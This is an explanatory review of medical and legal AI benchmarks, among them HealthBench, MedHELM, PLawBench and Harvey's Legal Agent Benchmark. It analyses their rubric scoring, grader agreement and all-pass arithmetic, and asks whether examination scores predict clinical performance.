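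Paired notes describe the same patient but differ in one decisive detail, so a model can't succeed just by recognising the kind of case. But they don't separate recall from application, because the notes don't state the medical rule. If a model fails to detect that a note names the wrong organism, it may have failed to recall which organism is typical, or recalled it and failed to apply it. SARA avoids this problem by supplying the text of the law.

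### The designs side by side

| Design | Could memory of the item produce a right answer? | Could clues or habits produce one? | Other causes of a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cases with the statute supplied | Yes, the cases are public | Rarely for tax amounts; often for yes-or-no questions | Arithmetic |
| Nonsense statutes | No | Always answering yes gets half right | Misunderstanding the question |
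| Altered law or facts | Only where the old answer still holds | As for the original tax cases | Harder sums, faults in the answer key |
| Model translates, program applies the law | Possibly, through remembered translations | Unlikely | Facts that don't fit the program's vocabulary |
| Contamination quiz | Yes, and this is what it measures | The original may stand out among its rewrites | None relevant, as it doesn't test application |
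| Invented gland, no textbook | No | Yes, and this is what it measures | None relevant, as the facts are unavailable |
| Correct option replaced | Memory of the old option no longer suffices | A liking for "none of the other answers" | Dislike of that option, a harder judgement |
| Paired clinical notes | Possibly, the notes are public | Giving every note the same verdict earns nothing | Missing medical knowledge |

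## Tests built from the work of doctors and lawyers

Questions about nonsense statutes and invented glands help to separate memory from application, but clients and patients never bring such questions to professionals. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 instead use patients' messages, hospital notes and the contracts in a company sale. These tasks rarely have one right answer, so many developers replace the answer key with a rubric, a list of criteria that experts write for each task. Scores on these tests are often far below the 95 percent that the best models get on MedQA, partly because of the scoring methods.

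### Grading with a rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 realistic conversations about health. The model under test writes the next reply, and grading works like this:

1. Physicians write criteria for the conversation and give each one a value between −10 and 10 points. In all, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation.
2. The model replies.
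3. A model grader reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. It repeats this for every criterion.
4. A program adds up the points for the criteria met and divides by the most points a reply could earn.

The Inspect Evals guide to a free version of *HealthBench* illustrates the scoring steps with a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants to start her on insulin, and she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for sending her to her doctor about the dose. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. A reply that does everything right gets all 22 points. One that ignores her fear of needles and invents a clinical detail, but is otherwise right, gets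 5 + 7 + 4 − 8 = 8 points, a score of 8/22, or 0.36.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which uses HealthBench to test two small models, writes the score for conversation $i$ as

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_{j} w_{ij}\, z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\, w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the value of criterion $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. The denominator includes only the positive points, and a reply scores below zero if its negative points outweigh its positive ones. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, or 0 if that average is negative.

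Scores depend heavily on what physicians put in the rubrics. About 39 percent of the criteria reward completeness and 33 percent accuracy. Physicians who answered without AI scored only 0.13, compared with 0.60 for OpenAI's o3. These scores are not proportional to medical knowledge, and the physicians probably lost points by writing shorter replies.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, show the same effect. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and graded the overviews with the physicians' rubrics. The overviews averaged 283 words and earned 38.2 percent of the available points, with scores of 54.2 percent for accuracy and 21.6 percent for completeness. Graders can still use a rubric to find dangerous content that an average would hide. Where physicians had written a criterion for a specific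 inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2 percent of the overviews made that claim.

### Agreement between graders and physicians

A model grader is only useful if it marks replies roughly as physicians would. To check this, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from 186 physicians, usually two for each pair of reply and criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of these pairs. That is a high rate, because they marked 77 percent of criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 65 percent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a little under 0.4. In a Japanese version of the test, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians agreed on 75.6 percent of items, with a kappa of 0.51.

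Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on the borderline ones. They were more than twice as likely to disagree when the conversation left out information or was ambiguous, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from how the conversations were written, and clearer, more complete conversations could reduce it.

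HealthBench uses a macro F1 score to measure how well its grader agrees with physicians. The score averages two F-scores, one for identifying criteria that the reply meets and one for those it misses, so a grader that marks everything as met scores only about 0.44. In a sample of 3,000 judgements, Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, the original grader, scored 0.707 against physicians, while physicians scored 0.681 against one another. By this measure, replacing GPT-4.1 with another physician would not make the marks more reliable.

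This result may not hold for the whole benchmark, because the physicians judged only 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across conversations, such as whether a reply recommends emergency care when needed. Most of the 48,562 criteria are specific to one conversation, and the check didn't cover them. These may be easier to judge, since many state a plain fact, such as that antibiotics don't treat viral infections.

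Two graders can also agree with physicians equally often and still give very different totals, because one may be too lenient and the other too strict. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that the grader Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 for agreement with physicians, above the physicians' own 0.672. Yet it gave gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points more on HealthBench than GPT-4.1 did as grader, and 11.6 points more on a subset of 1,000 hard conversations. Inspect Evals found that o3 scored 0.505 on a sample of 250 conversations with GPT-4o mini as the grader, nearly ten points below its published score. A HealthBench score is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the grader, and a five-point gap between scores from different graders may not reflect any difference between the models.

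### MedHELM: five kinds of clinical work

HealthBench covers conversations, but much of a hospital's work consists of notes, records and forms. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) describes a suite of benchmarks based on a list of these tasks. The researchers drafted 98 tasks in five categories and asked 29 clinicians from 14 specialties to check them. The clinicians assigned 96.7 percent of the subcategories to the categories the researchers had intended, and their comments helped expand the list to 121 tasks. The researchers found or built 37 benchmarks to cover every subcategory and kept 14 of the datasets private, partly so that developers couldn't train on them.

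| Category | Example | Benchmarks | Scores of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | Sorting patients' messages | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | Writing progress notes | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | Listing possible diagnoses | 12 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research assistance | Analysing trial data | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | Generating billing codes | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

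Models score higher in the table for writing notes than for administration, but the categories mix scoring methods, as LawBench's levels do. For 13 benchmarks with free-text answers, a "jury" of three models rates each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Every judge's average rating for clarity was above 4.7, so almost any answer got nearly full marks on one of the three ratings. A billing code, by contrast, has to match the code on record. Many of the free-text benchmarks are in the table's top two categories, so generous ratings could explain some of their lead.

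There is little evidence that the jury's ratings are reliable. Twenty clinicians rated 56 answers, and the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. With 56 answers, a difference that small could easily be chance. BERTScore, a much cheaper automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer, reached 0.44.

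MedHELM's comparisons between models are more reliable because every model faced the same mixture. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each won 66 percent of their head-to-head comparisons. Some models ranked very differently than on general benchmarks, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from the 86th percentile to the 44th. All nine models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the finding that general ability didn't determine it.

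Warner and colleagues found a similar shift within medicine. Gemini 3 Pro came first on their tasks with checkable answers, which include MedQA, but eighth out of 12 on the open-ended tasks, where GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 took the top two places. One of the judges, GPT-5 mini, is also from OpenAI and may have given higher scores to answers in a familiar style. A second judge from another developer marked most of the tasks, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

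### BRIDGE and the gap between 92 and 44.8

BRIDGE is a benchmark from researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. According to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), they tested 95 models on text from health records, case reports and consultations in nine languages. The tasks include triage, diagnosis, prognosis, extracting information and assigning billing codes. The best model scored 44.8 percent, although it had scored as high as 92 percent on medical examinations.

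The 47-point gap is not a measure of lost ability, because the two numbers are on different scales:

- Guessing earns 25 percent on a four-option examination but almost nothing when the answer is one billing code out of thousands.
- The examination score is the share of questions a model got right, while 44.8 is apparently an average over very different tasks. Medical Economics takes it to mean that the model "handled fewer than half" of the tasks, but a model that did moderately well on every task could have the same average.
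- The BRIDGE score covers nine languages, and licensing examinations are usually in one.
- Examinations have a human pass mark. The report gives no score for clinicians on BRIDGE, and two professional coders may well choose different codes for the same note.

Sources also disagree about whether BRIDGE uses real patient records. The MedHELM paper states that it doesn't, which contradicts the news report. That paper cites an earlier version of BRIDGE with 52 models, so the benchmark may have changed.

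BRIDGE shows that models with high examination scores can still make many errors on clinical text. But if the models with the best examination results also did best on BRIDGE, examinations would be useful for choosing a model, even if every model's score fell by half.

### One patient, five stages

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) took 21 models through 29 published teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, from start to finish, one step at a time. At each step the model answered questions on one of five tasks: listing the possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), choosing which tests to order, making the final diagnosis, choosing treatment, and other reasoning. Each model worked through every case three times. The case supplies the test results whichever tests the model chooses, whereas in MultiCogEval's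 diagnosis task the model sees only the results it asks for.

Medical Economics reported the main finding as a failure rate, writing that the models "failed to generate an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time", though they got the final diagnosis right more than 90 percent of the time. However, every model's overall accuracy was between 81 and 90 percent, and accuracy was only about 21 points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis.

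These figures fit together because of the marking. The questions have several correct options, and a model fails a question if it leaves out one correct option or includes one wrong one. Suppose a question lists ten possible diagnoses and a model judges each one correctly 85 percent of the time, independently. It gets the whole question right

$$0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$$

of the time, and so fails 80 percent of such questions. A model that lists nine of ten diagnoses correctly may still have missed the one that kills the patient, so strict marking has a purpose. But the failure rate doesn't mean that four in five lists were useless.

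Rao and colleagues also propose a new score, PrIME-LLM, that is meant to reward balanced ability. They plot the model's accuracy on each of the five kinds of task as a point on one of five spokes, join the points, and divide the area inside by the area for a perfect model. With accuracies $a_1$ to $a_5$ in order around the circle, this comes to

$$\text{PrIME-LLM} = \frac{a_1a_2 + a_2a_3 + a_3a_4 + a_4a_5 + a_5a_1}{5}$$

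A model with the same accuracy $a$ everywhere therefore scores $a^2$. Squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, so squaring alone would produce most of the wider spread that Rao and colleagues report (0.64 to 0.78). The new score ranked the models almost exactly as plain accuracy did (rank correlation 0.98).

Differential diagnosis was the weakest stage for nearly all the models. Rao and colleagues attribute this to models settling on one answer too early, when a doctor would keep several possibilities open, but the same pattern would appear if the differential questions had longer lists of correct options. The team left optional reasoning settings off and had no clinicians take the test, so the results don't show how far the models fall short of doctors.

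### PLawBench: clients who leave things out

Legal benchmarks have moved in the same direction. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 850 questions on Chinese law, built from court judgments, consultation records and law firms' cases. The questions cover 13 scenarios and come with about 12,500 criteria. The team recruited 39 legal experts, who spent an average of three hours on each question. It includes Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models.

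PLawBench has three tasks. In 60 consultations, the client tells a muddled story and may say "I was defrauded" when the law would call it something else. The client also leaves out facts that decide the case, and the model earns points for asking about them. In 750 case analyses, the model gives a conclusion, the relevant facts, its reasoning and the statutes. In 40 drafting tasks, it turns a client's disorganised account into a claim or a defence.

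A rubric can reveal gaps in an answer that reaches the right conclusion. In one case, a couple divorce on paper to qualify to buy a flat and keep their public rental housing, but go on living together. The question is how to divide lottery winnings. One model answered correctly that each owns half, and a model grader without a rubric gave the answer 76.5 points out of 80. With the rubric, the answer got 49. It earned full marks for its conclusion (10 out of 10), but left out why the couple had divorced (10 out of 20 for facts), relied on fraud where it should have discussed a major misunderstanding (24 out of 30 for reasoning) and omitted the article on dividing joint property (5 out of 20 for statutes).

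Of the 24 models, GPT-5.2 has the highest overall score, at 69.67 percent, but its lead may come from a mistake in the table. Its two drafting scores, 58.25 and 63.42, average 60.8, but the table gives 68.58. Using 60.8 would lower its overall score to about 67.4, slightly below GPT-5's 67.76. Errors in the drafting score have a large effect because drafting counts for 30 percent of the overall score, and each of the 40 drafting questions weighs about 11 times as much as a case analysis.

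In the case analyses, every model scored lowest on statutes (16 to 54 percent) and much higher on facts (68 to 92 percent). GPT-4 was also weak at reciting articles in LawBench, and GPT models sometimes cited statutes that had been repealed. A lawyer would look the article up, so a model with access to a legal database would probably do better than these scores suggest. A database would be less likely to fix poor judgement, as when some models drafted claims for clients who had no right to sue.

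Shi and colleagues tested three models as graders against three human experts on at least 10 percent of the questions in each area. Gemini 3 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.81 for case analysis, 0.72 for drafting and 0.86 for consultation. GPT-5.1 did as well on case analysis but reached only 0.47 on consultation. A grader that works for one kind of legal task may therefore be poor at another. Even a grader with a high correlation could be too generous to every answer, because correlation shows only that it ranks answers much as experts do.

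PRBench, which the data company Scale AI published in 2025, applies detailed rubrics to professional work in English and includes 500 legal tasks. Shi and colleagues, who developed the rival benchmark PLawBench, criticise it for using a general scoring scheme that doesn't follow the way lawyers reason. They have an interest in the comparison, but the complaint is reasonable. PLawBench gives credit for reasoning only if the steps come in a legally correct order, and most models lost points under that rule.

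### JurisBench: carrying a mistake forward

Rubrics usually treat each criterion separately, but in a lawsuit an early mistake undermines later work. *JurisBench* tests for this effect across four stages of Chinese civil litigation: naming the cause of action, identifying the points in dispute, writing the court's reasons and deciding the result. A model can be given the correct earlier answers at each stage, or it can work through all four using only its own answers.

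Suppose a man sues his former business partner for 50,000 yuan. If the model treats the money as a loan when it was an investment, it will look for a promise to repay, write reasons about that promise and probably reach the wrong result, even if its reasoning after the first step is faultless. If a model gets each of four stages right 85 percent of the time when the earlier ones are right, and never recovers from a mistake, it gets the whole case right about 52 percent of the time ($0.85^4$).

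JurisBench's developers call the resulting drop in leading models' scores an "illusion of competence". The single-stage scores overstate what a model can do alone, but they are not misleading if a lawyer checks each stage before the model goes on. The developers also report that models persistently struggle to find the precise statute, as they do in PLawBench.

### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

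The most demanding of these tests comes from Harvey, which builds AI agents for lawyers and so has a stake in the results. In May 2026 it released the Legal Agent Benchmark, which has more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. An agent here is a model that works through many steps, using tools to open and search case files, run code, and write and edit documents.

In one task, the agent receives the contracts of a company that is up for sale. It must write a report on which contracts let the other party cancel or object if the company's ownership changes. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the files.

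Harvey scores each task as pass or fail, and a task passes only if the work meets every criterion. The all-pass score is the share of tasks passed. Clawdbytes (2026) quotes Harvey's explanation that a report finding eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete". A missed risk could change the price of the deal or surface after it closes.

In Harvey's first tests, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 7.1 percent and GPT-5.5 got 2.1 percent. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, conclude that legal work is "far from saturated" and that the best legal agents will combine several models, since different models led in different areas of law. This conclusion suits Harvey, which sells agents built on other companies' models. Because the models passed so few tasks, the leader in one area may also be ahead by only a few.

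Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, another testing company, now run the benchmark too. They keep separate leaderboards on tasks that Harvey has not published, and their scores are not comparable with each other. The newest version from Artificial Analysis has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. Three judges from different developers grade each document, and a task gets no credit if the document contains a material hallucination (an invented or false statement that would mislead the reader). Artificial Analysis built this version with Harvey, so it is not a fully independent check on Harvey's choices.

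Astra for Law 6.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which includes models up to November 2026. It passed 20.8 percent of the 120 tasks, or about 25, while the general model GPT-6.2 Astra came second with 15.0 percent, or about 18. The order could change with another set of tasks. Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4 percent of the individual criteria.

### The arithmetic of all-pass scores

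A model can meet 94 percent of the criteria and pass a fifth of the tasks because each task gives it about 60 chances to fail. If a model meets each of $n$ criteria with probability $p$, independently, it passes the task with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = p^{\,n}$$

With 60 criteria and $p = 0.95$, that is 4.6 percent. With $p = 0.99$, it is 55 percent.

| Criteria met | 20 criteria | 60 criteria | 100 criteria |
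|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 67% | 30% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% | 90% |

All-pass scores therefore depend on the length of the rubric as well as on the model. A benchmark could lower every model's score by splitting each criterion in two. All-pass scores also make progress look uneven. Suppose a rubric has 60 criteria and a model passes each one independently. Improving from 90 to 95 percent of criteria halves the model's mistakes but raises its all-pass score only from 0.2 to 4.6 percent. Improving from 95 to 99 percent raises it to about 55 percent.

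Real mistakes are not independent, and the new scores show by how much. The "expected" column below applies the formula with 60 criteria.

| Model (maximum effort) | Criteria met (%) | Expected all-pass (%) | Actual all-pass (%) | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4 | 3 | 20.8 | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8 | 2 | 15.0 | 0.06 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0 | 9 | 8.9 | 1.68 |
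| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 0.75 |

Astra for Law passes about seven times as many tasks as it would if its mistakes were independent, so its mistakes must be concentrated in some of the tasks. We would expect this if some tasks are harder than others, and if missing one legal issue makes the model fail several criteria at once.

Muse Spark 1.3 meets more criteria than any other model in the top 15 but ranks tenth because of its hallucinations. If these were spread randomly across tasks, only about 19 percent of its documents would have none. Without the hallucination check, its all-pass score would presumably be much higher. In this case a low score does indicate a serious weakness, because a lawyer who relied on documents with hallucinations would be misled.

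Grading mistakes also lower the score. If a grader wrongly marks one in every hundred met criteria as unmet, a perfect document passes only 55 percent of the time. Few human graders are that reliable, and the physicians who graded HealthBench replies disagreed far more often than that. The highest achievable score may therefore be well below 100 percent. Scoring experienced lawyers on the same tasks would help to estimate it, and Vals AI has collected such baselines for some legal work.

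An all-pass score of 20 percent is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks legal ability. It is better evidence of whether a lawyer can send the document without checking it, which is the standard Harvey had in mind. Even for that purpose it can be too strict, because some criteria are not planted risks. Several criteria usually cover one issue, so a model that finds the issue but misses one detail still fails the task.

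At 94.4 percent of 60 criteria, the average document has three or four faults, and a lawyer who checks it isn't told where they are. If a clause is missing, the lawyer may have to reread the contracts to find the omission, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

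## Whether medical scores predict performance with patients

Doctors who scored higher on the American licensing examination have slightly lower death rates among their hospital patients. A language model's MedQA score may not predict how well it would care for people in the same way, because models reach their scores differently from doctors. Most studies of what those scores predict compare them with other tests, and the few in which patients and clinicians used the models have had mixed results.

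### Licensing scores and deaths in hospital

Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, matched the USMLE scores of 1,744 doctors with the records of 150,907 patients in 170 Pennsylvania hospitals. The patients had a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, a stroke or chronic obstructive lung disease, and 2.7 percent of them died in hospital. They averaged each doctor's scores on the three parts of the examination and adjusted for factors including the patient's age and other illnesses. An average score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6 percent lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.94, 95 percent interval 0.89 to 0.99).

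The death rate falls from about 2.66 to 2.51 percent, or roughly one fewer death per 640 patients. At the weak end of the interval, it would be about one fewer death per 3,800 patients.

The scores also explain little of the difference between doctors. On the log-odds scale that the study used, one standard deviation of score shifts the risk by about 0.07, and the remaining variance between doctors is about 0.19. The share due to the score is therefore roughly

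$$\frac{0.07^2}{0.07^2 + 0.19} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 percent. The true share may be higher, since people who failed the examination never got a licence and so don't appear in the data.

Norcini and colleagues had analysed the same Pennsylvania data in 2024 and found almost the same effect (5.5 percent lower odds), so the two papers amount to one piece of evidence. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a medical education blog post, lists objections to the earlier paper. The researchers had ties to the National Board of Medical Examiners, which holds the scores that outsiders would need to repeat the analysis. The study also attributes each outcome to one doctor, although "medicine is a team sport". That would more probably obscure a real link between scores and outcomes than create a false one.

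The most important objection for language models is that high scores help graduates get into better residency programmes, and the better programme may be what saves patients. In that case, scores would predict outcomes for doctors but not for models, which never do a residency.

In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists through 455,120 hospital stays by Medicare patients. Hospitalists are doctors who care only for hospital patients, and Norcini and colleagues had left them out. The scores came from the board certification examination in internal medicine, which doctors take after residency. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores were 8.0 percent less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, or about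 one fewer death per 360 patients. The analysis compared doctors within the same hospital, so better hospitals can't explain the gap, though better residencies could.

Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors at the end of residency had no detectable link with patient deaths. The written exam predicted deaths better, even though the ratings rank higher on Miller's pyramid because they come from people who had watched the doctors work.

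Written exam scores, however, predict clinical skills poorly. *An examination of the relationship between clinical skills examination performance* (2003) reports correlations of only 0.16 to 0.38 between scores on Step 2 of the USMLE and scores on a clinical skills examination, in samples of 6,372 graduates of foreign medical schools and 858 American students.

### The argument that the link won't carry over

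Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, see "no compelling reason to assume" that licensing examinations serve the same purpose for models as for people. Spelled out, the argument goes something like this:

1. A licensing examination samples a candidate's knowledge. It is a proxy for readiness to treat patients, much as a college entrance test is a proxy for success at college.
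2. The proxy works for people because candidates have also trained on wards, so knowledge usually comes with other skills, such as taking a history.
3. A model learns from text and has spent no time on wards, so its knowledge needn't come with those skills.
4. The evidence about doctors therefore doesn't apply to models, and somebody has to test the link on models directly.

Few people would dispute the first step. The second is weaker than it looks, because written and practical scores are only loosely correlated even in people. Most of the disagreement is about the third.

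A simple model helps here. Let $K$ be the knowledge that the examination measures, $S$ the other skills that patient care needs, and $Y = aK + bS$ the quality of care. With $K$ and $S$ both on a standard scale, the covariance between the examination and the quality of care is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(K, Y) = a + b\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between knowledge and other skills among the test-takers. Medical school sets $\rho$ for doctors. For models, it depends on how developers build them. Alaa and colleagues are right that the first value tells us nothing about the second, but the second could still be large. Models with more parameters and better training tend to improve at nearly everything together, and then the best examinee would also be the best clinician, for reasons that have nothing to do with wards.

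A model that scores 95 percent on MedQA may well be a much worse clinician than a person with the same score, but models that rank higher on the benchmark may still perform better with patients. That ranking would be enough for choosing between two models, but deciding whether to use either one with patients requires knowing how well it performs with them.

The reply is weaker when a developer raises $K$ alone, for example by fine-tuning on examination questions, because $\rho$ then falls and the ranking becomes misleading.

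### MedQA questions matched to patient records

Alaa and colleagues tried to test whether benchmark scores predict performance on real cases. They took MedQA questions whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, and matched each question to ten of a large academic hospital's progress notes in which the doctor had written that drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". They compared the models' accuracy on the questions with their accuracy on the matched cases, which had no answer options.

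They also report $\alpha$, the accuracy on real cases among those whose matching question the model had answered correctly. They find it little better than overall accuracy on real cases and conclude that a right answer on MedQA doesn't strongly predict a right answer in practice. But the overall figure already includes the cases behind $\alpha$, so a fairer comparison is with the cases whose question the model got *wrong*. If $m$ is accuracy on MedQA and $r$ is accuracy on real cases, that figure, $\beta$, follows from

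$$r = m\alpha + (1-m)\beta$$

The last column of the table is calculated this way, on the assumption that all the published figures cover the same questions.

| Model | MedQA (%) | Real cases (%) | Real cases after a right MedQA answer (%) | After a wrong one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | 18 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | 40 |
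| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | 19 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | 11 |

Four of the seven models were at least two and a half times as likely to get the matching cases right when they answered the MedQA question correctly. This is a substantial link at the level of single questions, and Alaa and colleagues understate it in their summary. Part of the link may exist only because common diseases are easy in both settings.

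The models' ranking on MedQA didn't carry over to the real notes. The rank correlation between the two sets of accuracy scores is about zero. (According to the paper's text, GPT-4 was best on MedQA, but in its table PMY MedLlama scored higher.) GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowered its accuracy there, but excluding it raises the correlation only to about 0.1. GPT-4's MedQA score of 71 is also well below the 86 that others have measured, so the test conditions may have been unusual. Seven models are also too few to rule out a strong correlation in either direction.

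### Kim and Yoon's 702 evaluations

*Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) provides a better test of the ranking because it covers many more models and clinical tasks, drawn from published studies. Kim and Yoon's search found 19,322 papers, of which they kept 168 that compared at least three language models on a medical task. These contain 702 evaluations of 85 models on 195 tasks. They then collected the models' scores on nine medical benchmarks and six general ones. For each clinical task, they measured how closely each benchmark's ranking of the models matched the task's ranking, and averaged the results, giving larger studies more weight.

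MedQA was the best predictor of performance on the clinical tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.588. The medical benchmarks correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.787 on average.

Kim and Yoon also report Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If we ignore ties, the rankings agree on a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of pairs. MedQA's tau was 0.52, so the better of two models scored higher on MedQA about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

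| Clinical tasks | Number of tasks | Rank correlation with MedQA | Pairs in the same order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 | 87 |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 | 82 |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 | 81 |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 | 72 |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 | 73 |
| Extracting information from records | 13 | 0.28 | 60 |

The first row rests on five tasks, so it could easily be far off. With only three models, the rank correlation can take just four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), and the tasks compared 3.6 models on average. The weak result for information extraction is easier to believe, because finding a tumour's stage takes little medical knowledge but careful reading of a long report, which MedQA doesn't test.

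Kim and Yoon describe the 702 evaluations as "real-world clinical performance", but none of the main sources of tasks, which were clinical vignettes (short written cases), quizzes, board examinations and frequently asked questions, involves treating a patient. Multiple-choice tests made up 66.0 percent of the evaluations and 16.2 percent came from board examinations, so much of the data shows how well one examination predicts another. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 with tasks from board examinations and 0.54 with vignettes. But it predicted human experts' ratings (0.55) nearly as well as it predicted multiple-choice scores (0.60), so the headline figure doesn't depend entirely on shared format.

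Nobody had published a score for 42.4 percent of the combinations of model and medical benchmark, so Kim and Yoon estimated each missing score from the model's other scores. They tested the method by hiding some known scores, and its estimates were off by only about two points on average. But filling in one benchmark from the others makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are, and MedQA's lead over the next-best benchmark was only 0.026.

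Results from non-medical tests support the idea that medical benchmarks predict clinical performance mostly because they measure general ability. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, predicted clinical performance at 0.540, level with the medical benchmark MedMCQA (0.539). HumanEval, a programming test, reached 0.524, seemingly because models that write better code also tend to answer medical questions better.

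This supports using MedQA to rank models but weakens the case that it measures medical skill in particular. However, more than half the evaluations were of GPT models, and GPT-3.5 is presumably easy to tell from GPT-4 on any test. The studies also date from before 2025 and include no models trained to reason at length. Today's best models score within a point or two of one another on MedQA, so their order is partly noise and can't predict much. The data on doctors were similarly limited because they included only doctors who had passed.

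### Examinations against practice tests

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Bang, 2025) reviews 39 medical benchmarks and sorts them into 21 that test knowledge, 15 that test practice and three that test both. Leading models scored 84 to 90 percent on the knowledge tests and 45 to 69 percent on the practice tests. Bang calls examination scores "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness" and argues that the evidence doesn't justify letting models work without human oversight.

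The gap doesn't support quite so strong a claim. Bang gave the ranges of scores from individual studies without pooling them, because the tests use different measures. The practice range includes HealthBench, where physicians without AI earned only 13 percent of the rubric points, so by the same reasoning doctors would have a very large gap between knowledge and practice. As with BRIDGE, models can score lower and still rank in the same order.

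Bang also cites a cleaner comparison, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82 percent on written cases to 62.7 percent when the information came from a conversation with the patient.

Newer benchmarks also give some evidence on the ranking. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 tasks written by clinicians, each with a virtual patient, clinical tools and its own criteria for success. The best models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, succeeded on fewer than 30 percent of tasks, although diagnostic accuracy reached 90.7 percent. Some of that gap must come from the number of criteria, as with the all-pass scores in law. But some models also diagnosed well from a complete chart and much worse in conversation, while others did better when they talked to the patient. A test that supplies the whole chart, as MedQA does, can't rank these two kinds of model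 correctly for a job that involves interviewing people.

AgentClinic-MedQA turns MedQA questions into consultations where the model has to ask for the facts. According to *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (2025), a model's score on the original questions didn't predict its score on the consultations.

Exam rankings fail most clearly for models fine-tuned on medical data. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), several fine-tuned models that had gained a lot on MedQA, including MedGemma-4B, did worse than their own base models on MR-Bench, a test of reasoning about clinical records. The large general models also did best on MR-Bench, scoring about 60 percent. MultiCogEval had found the same pattern in its diagnosis task, and Kim and Yoon found that medical fine-tuning brought no substantial advantage on clinical tasks. MedQA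 scores are fairly informative, but much less so for models that have been prepared for the test.

### General models against clinical tools

Many doctors use products built for medicine instead of general chatbots. OpenEvidence says that 40 percent of American physicians use its product, and it has announced a perfect score on the USMLE. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general models on 500 random MedQA questions and 500 single-reply HealthBench prompts.

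| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4 | 87.7 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 75.2 |

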